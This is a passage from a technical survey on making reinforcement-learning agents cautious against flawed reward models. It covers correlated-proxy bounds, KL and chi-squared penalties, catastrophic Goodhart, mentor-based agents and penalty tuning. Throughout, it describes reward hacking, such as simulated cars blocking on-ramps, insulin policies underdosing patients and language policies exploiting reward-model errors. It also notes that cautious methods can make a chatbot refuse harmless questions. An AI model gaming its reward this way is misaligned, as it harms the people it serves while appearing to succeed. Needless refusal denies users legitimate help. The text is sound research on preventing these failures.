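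Siththaranjan and colleagues used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to check whether each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. Using the low quantile instead of the mean made this mistake less common. They compared scores for existing responses, which is an easier test than training a policy to maximise the low-quantile score and looking at what it writes.

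With the low quantile, a low rating under either standard is in effect enough to reject an answer. This helps against jailbreaks, but it could also make a chatbot refuse a harmless question about medicines if some annotators had objected to similar answers. It does not protect against a harm that none of the annotators recognised.

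## Worst-case guarantees when the reward error is unknown

A cautious agent usually needs some sign that a score is doubtful, such as disagreement between reward models, but some errors give no sign. Some researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that cover whole classes of errors, including those nobody can detect or describe. These guarantees assume that the reward is roughly right about ordinary behaviour, and they weaken as the agent moves away from that behaviour.

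### Rewards that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) begins with how people come to trust a flawed reward. A designer imagines typical behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In one traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, and the goal is to keep journeys short. Average speed seems like a good reward, because higher speeds mean shorter journeys when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

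Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy can be learned or written by hand, and it can be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the reference policy never produces. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

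They tested this definition on five tasks: the traffic simulator, setting lockdown levels in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, training a chatbot against a small reward model, and watering tomatoes in a grid world. On every task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. Optimising the proxy without restraint broke the correlation and pushed the true reward below the reference policy's.

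### A bound for every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat every reward function with correlation $\rho$ as a candidate for the true reward. Their agent looks for the policy that does best under the worst candidate:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_\rho} J(\pi, R).$$

The set $\mathcal{R}_\rho$ is infinite, but the minimum has an exact formula. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the results $P$ and $T$. Any $T$ with correlation $\rho$ then has the form

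$$T = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E,$$

where the error $E$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is uncorrelated with $P$.

Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the *occupancy measure* of policy $\pi$, the discounted share of time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Let $L = \mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the reference policy's. The variance of $L$ under the reference policy is the *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2$. Part of the change in behaviour follows the proxy and raises its average from 0 to $p$. The remaining change has size $\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$, and in the worst case the error $E$ is lowest exactly where this remaining change leads. The new policy's gain in true reward is therefore at least

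$$\rho\,p - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

Suppose a policy scores one standard deviation higher on the proxy than the reference policy, and $\chi^2 = 4$. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least $0.9 - 0.436 \times 1.732 \approx 0.15$ standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound is $0.5 - 0.866 \times 1.732 = -1.0$, so the policy could be one standard deviation worse than the reference.

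Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a similar bound, $\big(p - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}\big)/\rho$, which gives 0.14 and −1.46 for the same two cases. Both bounds are positive exactly when $p > \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so they guarantee improvement for the same policies. In the example, this requires a correlation above 0.87. When neither bound guarantees an improvement, the newer one gives a tighter limit on the damage.

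This approach covers errors that an ensemble cannot detect, because an error that all the reward models share still lowers the correlation with the true reward. However, nobody can calculate this correlation without knowing some true rewards.

### Where the reference policy never goes

The correlation gives little information about behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a million times, that answer's true reward could be 1,000 standard deviations below average and the overall standard deviation could still be 1, as assumed. A new policy that gives the answer 10% of the time could then lose 100 standard deviations of expected true reward. This loss matches the square root of the new policy's $\chi^2$, which is about 10,000.

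If the reference policy *never* gives an answer, that answer affects neither the correlation nor the standard deviation, and its true reward could be anything. Both theorems exclude policies that give such answers. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so $\chi^2$ is always finite, but for very unusual texts the bound is too low to be useful.

### Results on the five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), which subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward. They estimate $L$ with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's.

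The usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of individual actions, and the insulin task shows how that can fail. A policy can save money by making each dose slightly smaller. Each action looks normal, but the effects add up and the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. The reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy with no penalty lowered it to −599.0. A $\chi^2$ penalty on action probabilities gave −74.8, while one on the occupancy measure gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives single answers but differ for agents that act over many steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a bound like theirs.

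Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO. The table gives true rewards in each task's own units and worst-case rewards in standard deviations relative to the reference policy. The worst-case rewards exclude behaviour that the discriminator or sampling identified as absent from the reference policy.

| Task | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
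|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy on all five tasks, and ORPO did so on four. ORPO earned more than max-min on three tasks, but its developers had used the true reward to choose its settings. Max-min had better worst-case performance than ORPO on every task, often by a very large factor.

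However, the reference policy's worst case is exactly 0, because its $p$ and $\chi^2$ are both 0. Every max-min policy in the table has a worst case below 0, so it does worse than the reference policy on the objective it was trained to maximise. A perfect optimiser could not produce this result, since it could always return the reference policy. The theorem therefore certifies none of these policies. They did well because the true reward was much more favourable to them than the worst candidate.

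Making the agent more cautious did not fix this. An assumed correlation of 0.1 should in theory keep it very close to the reference policy, but on all four tasks where Liu and colleagues tried this setting, the true reward fell below the reference policy's, to 0.13 on the tomato task and −169 on the insulin task.

Liu and colleagues got better guarantees from a second version of the method, which considers fewer candidates because it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features. The worst case over these weights was 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When they recalculated it using the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. As in Lavaland, the guarantee depends on having the right features.

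All of these methods also rely on the discriminator's estimate of $L$, which is least reliable for rare behaviour. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's discriminator for longer on the traffic task, the policy spent about half as much time in unfamiliar situations. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator detected no unfamiliar behaviour, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed it.

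### How a KL penalty can fail

Most developers instead use a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves from a reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can fail completely when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. For a heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

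The proof relies on moving a little probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1. A new policy scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average score is about 15 higher, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead scores above a million once in 100,000 answers gains about the same amount, with a KL divergence of just 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same kind of change raises the average score by about as much as the KL divergence in nats, however large $t$ is.

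If the true reward has no heavy tail, such a small KL divergence can hardly change its average. The learned score can then grow without bound while the true reward stays at the reference policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit. This can fail if the errors aren't independent of the true reward. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and only answers within one standard deviation of average quality have scoring errors, with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of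 quality. However, nearly all the highest scores come from ordinary answers with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never yields an average quality above 1.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model and 16,000 chatbot texts with the larger one. The scores looked approximately normal, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and an average score only about 0.02 higher.

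The reward models appeared light-tailed, although no search can cover all possible texts. If the reward models that Gao and colleagues used were similar, heavy tails can't easily explain the overoptimisation they observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true quality are not independent, because the features that cause a reward model to overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

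Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### What a chi-squared penalty changes

The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio $L$, while $\chi^2$ depends on the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed example, one policy has a KL divergence of 0.15 and a $\chi^2$ value of about 100,000. The other has a KL divergence of only 0.0003, so a KL penalty barely affects it, but its $\chi^2$ value is about 100 million.

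For a single prompt, the effect is easy to calculate. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - c}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $c$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's probability therefore rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially.

Suppose the reference policy gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a good answer 49.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them at 0, 1 and 2, while their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.91, and the reference policy's average true reward is 0.49. Optimising the learned score gives these averages:

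| $\beta$ | True reward with KL penalty | True reward with $\chi^2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | −4.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | −5.00 | 0.39 |

A developer who knew the true reward could find a safe weight for either penalty, but the $\chi^2$ penalty leaves much more room for error.

A result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains the difference. They prove that optimising $\hat r$ with a KL penalty changes the average true reward by exactly

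$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{\hat r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]}\right).$$

When $\beta$ is small, the exponential is much larger for the top-scoring answers than for the rest, so the result depends almost entirely on whether those few answers are good. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, the change in expected true reward is $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r^*, \hat r)/\beta$, provided that no answer's probability reaches zero. This is positive whenever the two rewards are positively correlated, however wrong the reward model is about the answer it scores highest. In the table, the formula applies only at $\beta = 1$, because the poor answer's probability drops to zero at the smaller weights. At $\beta = 0.01$, the policy is worse than the reference.

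The price is slower progress towards answers that are both rare and excellent, because the formula treats them just like exploits.

### Guarantees from the average error

The pointwise guarantee for a cautious policy needs a bound on the reward model's error for every answer the policy might reach. A $\chi^2$ penalty needs only the average squared error on the reference policy's own answers, $\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(\hat r - r^*)^2]$. Define a policy's *coverage coefficient* as $C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}] = 1 + \chi^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

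$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r - r^*]\big| \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}.$$

A reward model that overrates one answer in 1,000 by one point and is otherwise correct has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.032. A policy that always gives the overrated answer has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, so the bound is $0.032 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} = 1$ point, which is exactly the model's error on that answer.

The same three steps as before show that an agent that maximises its average score minus $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$ falls short of any other policy $\pi$ by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. The reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, so the agent can be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than that policy.

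Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, extend this kind of guarantee to direct preference optimisation. Their method, $\chi$PO, changes one line of the algorithm, replacing a logarithm with a function that adds a $\chi^2$ penalty to the usual KL penalty. As with other pessimistic methods, the number of comparisons it needs depends on how well the data cover the policy the developers hope to match. The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no equally strong guarantee is possible if people's preferences do not come from a single underlying reward.

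A second paper applies the same idea to choosing among sampled answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first ask how well any method could do with an imperfect reward model and unlimited computation. They prove that for every method, and every coverage level $C$ from 16 up to the highest possible, there is a problem on which the method falls short of some policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$ by at least

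$$\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 100$, the loss is 0.25. More samples cannot remove it, because the missing information is about the reward.

Best-of-$n$ can come close to this limit if the reference policy covers good answers very thoroughly and the developer picks the right $n$. It provably gets worse with too many samples. Huang and colleagues propose *inference-time pessimism*, which draws answers from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability chosen so that the accepted answers follow the $\chi^2$-penalised policy. They prove that this method matches the limit up to a constant factor and that extra samples do not make it worse. On GSM8K, with an OpenAssistant reward model, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while that of inference-time pessimism levelled off without falling.

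The evidence from training is less clear. On Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot task, the $\chi^2$ penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across runs with the KL penalty, which was 0.27.

Like the correlation, $\varepsilon$ includes errors that all reward models share, and developers cannot measure it without the true reward.

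### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a *mentor* as the source of familiar behaviour, meaning a person or trusted program that can choose an action for the agent. The agent considers a long, possibly infinite list of *world-models*, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent updates each model's probability using Bayes' rule.

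At every step, the agent collects the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share $B$, for instance 95%. It then finds the plan with the best worst case among them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_B} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the return of policy $\pi$ if world-model $\nu$ is true. To decide whether to act, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this is higher than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible return.

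Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-B}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here $\mu_E$ is a world-model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its prior probability. No evidence from before $E$ can make $\mu_E$ less probable relative to the true world-model, because the two make the same predictions until then. If $B$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ always stays in the agent's set. Any plan that would cause $E$ at once then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

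The theorem doesn't require anyone to describe $E$ or know that it is dangerous. It can cover a new way of exploiting a reward model, because that is an event that has never happened. But the agent may have to be extremely cautious. If $\mu_E$ has a prior probability of one in a million, then to keep the risk below 1%, the agent can ignore at most a hundred-millionth of its beliefs. Letting the mentor act alone for a while can reduce the caution needed, because it gives the agent evidence for the true world-model, which also makes $\mu_E$ more probable.

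The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5. Whatever the value of $B$, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter cannot say how long this takes. No agent can guarantee a limited loss in every environment, because some environments contain traps, which are mistakes that no later action can undo.

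The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent's world-models must include both the true world and $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can check within similar limits. The rewards the agent actually observes must also stay above some fixed positive number. The theorem does not restrict the mentor's actions, so a catastrophe is unlikely overall only if the mentor avoids it too. A computer could run the agent only with a very simple set of world-models, so developers would have to use approximations that the theorem does not cover.

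### When the default is harmful

All of these guarantees depend on a safe default, either a reference policy or a mentor. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking so that a policy that does as much harm as the reference policy does not count, however great the harm. Liu and colleagues use candidate rewards that all give the reference policy the same average, and they note that the value of this average does not affect which policy the agent chooses. The agent would make the same choice whether the reference policy injured one patient a year or a thousand, if everything else in the formula stayed the same.

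A cautious agent can improve on a harmful reference policy only if that policy already gives some better answers. Suppose half of its answers are harmful and the proxy scores them two standard deviations below the rest. A policy that drops the harmful answers has $p = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$. The second term of the bound is then zero, so the true reward must rise by $\rho$ standard deviations, and even a weak correlation guarantees an improvement.

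The bound doesn't help if the reference policy *always* does harm. For example, if the reference policy is an insulin pump schedule that always gives patients too little, any policy that gives the right dose has an infinite $\chi^2$. Its worst case is therefore unlimited, while the worst case for continuing to undertreat patients is zero.

Results on simulated tasks suggest how much a poor default can limit improvement. On Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin and traffic tasks, the best penalised policies achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. On the pandemic task, they achieved only about 20%, even though the researchers had used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty.

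Cohen and Hutter's agent can sometimes recognise that doing nothing is harmful, because its world-models predict the return of every plan, including inaction. If a probable world-model predicts that waiting will lead to disaster, waiting also has a bad worst case. But a remedy that nobody has tried is also an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave it to the mentor. The theorem also does not protect against the agent repeating a harm that the mentor has already caused, because that harm would not be unprecedented.

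Developers can choose a different default, such as refusing to answer or switching the machine off. Refusing works for a chatbot asked about weapons, but a car that stops in the fast lane or a pump that stops giving insulin can kill someone. To choose a default, developers must judge how bad its consequences are, which requires evidence about the true reward that does not come from the default itself.

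## Choosing the confidence level

After choosing a safe default, a developer must still decide how cautious the agent should be. Every method has a setting for this, but developers can rarely derive its value from the theory. The right value depends mainly on how inaccurate the reward model is for behaviour that appears only after training begins.

### What developers have to set

| Method | Setting | Change that adds caution |
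|---|---|---|
| Score minus a penalty | penalty weight $\lambda$ | raise |
| CVaR over reward functions | tail fraction $\alpha$ | lower |
| Minimum over an ensemble | number of models $k$ | raise |
| Mixture of mean and CVaR | weight on the tail $c$ | raise |
| Worst case over correlated rewards | assumed correlation $\rho$ | lower |
| Worst case over probable world-models | share of beliefs $B$ | raise |

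The assumed correlation describes the reward model, so it has a correct value that developers could in principle measure. The weight $c$ expresses how much average reward a developer would give up for a better tail, which no measurement can settle. The penalty weight $\lambda$ has to make up for an uncertainty estimate that is too small and also expresses an attitude to risk. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a freely tuned $\lambda$ partly compensates for a badly calibrated ensemble.

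Cohen and Hutter's theorem gives a formula relating the share of beliefs $B$ to the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. But the formula contains the prior probability of a world-model that predicts zero reward after that catastrophe, and nobody can calculate that prior without first describing the catastrophe.

### Tuning requires the true reward

Machine-learning developers usually choose a setting by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. To choose a cautious agent's confidence level this way, they would have to train a policy at each level and score its answers by the true reward. A developer who could easily get those scores would train on them and have little need for caution.

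Researchers get around this by tuning against a score that developers would not have. In experiments with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues used the gold score to tune the KL weight, and chose 0.1 for the ensemble mean and 0.01 for the other methods. A value copied from one method to another could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten. Liu and colleagues point out that tuning ORPO by the true reward is infeasible in practice.

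Ordinary validation is a poor guide to whether a reward model will lead to overoptimisation. When Coste and colleagues optimised against five single reward models in turn, the one with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower errors did.

Human judges could compare the trained policies directly, but small differences take many comparisons to detect. If people prefer one policy's answers 55% of the time, a developer needs about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The optimiser's curse also applies to tuning. If ten settings are equally good and the developer keeps the one with the best measured score, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

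A second reward model could act as the judge. Choosing the best of ten policies optimises against the judge much less than training would, just as best-of-10 sampling moves a policy by only 1.4 nats. A reward model that would fail as a training target might therefore still rank ten policies well. But its errors have to differ from those of the first reward model. If the two share an error, the judge will tend to rank the policy trained with the least cautious setting highest, because that policy exploits the error most.

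### A longer search needs a larger penalty

Even a perfect uncertainty estimate doesn't determine $\lambda$, because the penalty has to grow with the number of answers the agent can choose from. In the earlier example, the agent chose between one familiar answer worth 1 and 100 worthless novel ones, whose scores had a standard deviation of 1. A penalty of two standard deviations failed 23% of the time.

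Now suppose there are 10,000 novel answers. The familiar answer still has a penalised score of about 0.8, so a novel answer needs an original score of about 2.8 to beat it. Each novel answer has only a 0.26% chance of scoring that high, but about 26 of the 10,000 will, so the agent almost always returns a worthless answer.

To find a sufficient penalty, let the errors be normal with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a given answer is overrated by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the chance that any of $n$ answers is overrated by more than $t$ is at most $n e^{-t^2/2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk $\delta$ gives

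$$t = \sqrt{2\ln(n/\delta)},$$

which grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The table gives the exact multiple that covers every novel answer in 95% of cases when the errors are independent. The last column is the score that a novel answer then needs to beat the familiar one.

| Novel answers $n$ | Failures with a penalty of 2 | Multiple needed | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
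| 100 | 23% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

The multiple grows slowly, but a fixed value of 2 fails quickly. The last column shows the drawback of raising the multiple. With a penalty of 2, the agent would usually accept a novel answer that was truly worth 3, but with a penalty of 4.4, it would nearly always reject that answer in favour of one worth 1.

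Reinforcement learning has no fixed number of candidates, but the KL divergence from the reference policy plays a similar role. If the reward model's errors on the reference policy's answers are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average score of a policy at a divergence of $K$ nats can be too high by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This bound is about $4.5\sigma$ at 10 nats and about $15\sigma$ at 114 nats, which is how far Xu and colleagues' policy moved without a KL penalty. A value of $\lambda$ that is safe early in training may therefore be too small later.

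These figures describe a bad case. Real answers resemble one another, so their errors are correlated, and 10,000 answers give fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a large error. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues' ensembles held up at 12,500 samples with a moderate penalty.

### What a small ensemble can express

With five equally likely reward models, each has a probability of 20%. The CVaR of the worst 20% is therefore the lowest score, and lowering $\alpha$ below 0.2 doesn't change it. An ensemble would need 100 equally likely models for the worst 1% to contain one whole model, and developers rarely train more than ten.

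A penalty based on the standard deviation only appears to avoid this limit. Although $\lambda$ can be any number, five scores give a poor estimate of the spread. For normal errors, the relative error of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is 71% for five models, 47% for ten and 20% for fifty. If the true standard deviation is 1, the estimate from five models will fall between 0.35 and 1.67 in 95% of cases. A penalty meant to be two standard deviations could then be as small as 0.7 or as large as 3.3.

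Search makes this worse, because some bad answers will look certain by luck. About one answer in 5,000 will have an estimated standard deviation less than a tenth of the true one. Among 10,000 novel answers, the agent will find about two of these.

The multiples in the table therefore apply only if the developer knows the true spread. A developer might instead average five models with independent normal errors and estimate the standard error of that average from their disagreement. The multiple needed then rises from 3.3 to about 8.6 for 100 answers, and from 4.4 to about 28 for 10,000. It grows roughly as the fourth root of $n$, much faster than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

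Coste and colleagues count it as a major advantage of the minimum that it has no setting to tune. The number of models is a setting, however. If the models' errors are independent and standard normal, the lowest of the scores lies below the true reward by these amounts on average:

| Models | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the minimum below the mean | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

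Taking the minimum of five models amounts to a penalty of 1.16 standard deviations. Reaching the 4.4 standard deviations needed for 10,000 answers would take roughly 100,000 models. The penalty shrinks when the models share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the minimum of five models is only 0.37 of one model's standard deviation below their mean, and no confidence level removes the shared part of the error.

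Coste and colleagues gained noticeably from adding a fourth model but little from adding a fifth. Extra caution alone does not explain this difference, because the minimum falls by similar amounts with each addition (0.18 and 0.13).

### Sweeps over the penalty weight

Published sweeps differ on how much the setting matters. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked well, and they suggest that it may not need tuning. A value of 0.5 did best with best-of-n. Their penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance, which may make the exact value less important. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 across the models loses 0.5, or half a standard deviation, while one with a standard deviation of 4 loses 8, or two standard deviations.

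Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of best-of-n on GSM8K for six values of $\lambda$. They put the reward and the penalty on the same scale and dropped the reward at $\lambda = 1$, so $\lambda$ is a mixing weight. At 0.8, the penalty counts about four times as much as the reward. They also tried a weaker uncertainty estimate, based on the features of a random network.

| Accuracy | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.4$ | $\lambda = 0.6$ | $\lambda = 0.8$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
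|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model features: best | 78.9% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
| Reward-model features: at 512 samples | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Random features: best | 78.9% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Random features: at 512 samples | 71.2% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.9% |

With the better estimate, accuracy peaks at a confidence level of 0.8. Too little caution lowers accuracy more than too much. At 512 samples, ignoring the penalty lowers it by 9.8 points, while ignoring the reward lowers it by 1.2.

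With random features, the best value of $\lambda$ depends on how many answers the agent samples. Every increase in $\lambda$ lowers peak accuracy, so a developer who could stop at the ideal number of samples should use no penalty, but one committed to 512 samples should use 0.8. The best value also depends on the task. The penalty alone did best on the two less familiar benchmarks, so someone who tuned $\lambda$ on school mathematics would have chosen 0.8 and done worse on both.

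### When more caution makes things worse

Xu and colleagues warn that an over-pessimistic reward model underestimates good policies, so training excludes them. The remaining behaviour can be worse than mediocre, as with Brown and colleagues' car that never merges. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

The results changed sharply when Liu and colleagues varied the assumed correlation. The table gives the true reward of their max-min policies for five of the nine values they tried.

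| Assumed correlation | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.5 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.3 | −118.3 | 7.68 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.8 | −125.1 | 7.38 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.0 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.1 | −48.2 | 0.37 |
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 5.96 |

None of the nine correlation values produced policies that beat the reference policy on all four tasks. Beating it required a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 on the traffic task and at least 0.7 on the pandemic and insulin tasks. Part of this variation probably comes from imperfect training, which also left the policies' worst cases below the reference policy's.

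Liu and colleagues chose the correlation for each task using the policy's worst-case return, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. The chosen values gave the highest true reward in the sweep on the pandemic and tomato tasks, and close to the highest on traffic. But on the insulin task, the chosen value gave a true reward of −48.2, while a correlation of 0.8 would have given −33.3.

The rule is less reliable than these results suggest. A higher assumed correlation allows fewer harmful candidates, so the same policy usually looks safer under it. The worst case of the tomato policy trained at 0.4 rises from −1.66 to −0.05 as the correlation used to judge it goes from 0.1 to 0.9. Judging every policy at one correlation removes this bias but creates a different problem. At 0.4, the tomato policy trained at 0.1 has a better worst case than the one trained at 0.4 (−1.12 against −1.37),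 yet its true reward was 0.13 and the other's was 8.24. (These worst cases leave out behaviour that the reference policy never produced.)

### Choosing from a frontier

Brown and colleagues calculate the best policy for many values of $c$ rather than choosing one in advance, and they plot each policy's average return against its CVaR. The resulting frontier shows how much the average return falls for each improvement in the tail, and in their machine-replacement test it fell only slightly.

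The frontier is useful because equal changes in $c$ can have very unequal effects. Take the earlier plain answer, which all ten reward models score at 0.9, and the suspect answer, which eight models score at 2 and two at −1. Switching to the suspect answer raises the average by 0.5 and lowers the CVaR of the worst 20% by 1.9. The agent therefore prefers the suspect answer when

$$0.5\,(1-c) > 1.9\,c,$$

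that is, when $c$ is below about 0.21. Moving $c$ from 0.2 to 0.22 reverses the agent's choice, and moving it from 0.3 to 1 has no effect. A sweep that happens to avoid the threshold will make the method look insensitive to its setting.

Developers can draw the frontier without knowing the true reward, but they compute both axes from the posterior over reward functions. If the posterior is overconfident, the frontier will understate the risk of every policy on it.

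### Tying the penalty to the KL weight

Hahami and colleagues derive the variance penalty from an adversary, which suggests a default of $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the KL weight that developers already have to choose. This default solves the problem of scale because the penalty grows in proportion to the rewards. If every reward doubles, a developer has to double $\beta$ to get the same policy, which halves $\lambda$, but the variance quadruples, so the penalty doubles. The agent is also more cautious when a weak KL penalty lets the policy move further, as it should be according to the argument about search pressure.

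However, the two weights serve different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues note that a developer might want some multiple of $\beta$ instead. A developer who trusts the reward model more would naturally lower $\beta$, but the rule would then raise the penalty for uncertainty.

They report no experiment that tests the rule, but Coste and colleagues' settings allow a rough check. A KL weight of 0.01 worked well with their variance penalty, and for that weight the rule would give $\lambda = 50$. Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$, a hundredth of that. The suspect answer's scores have a variance of 1.44, so $\lambda = 50$ would give it a penalised score of about −71, even though none of the ten models scores it below −1.

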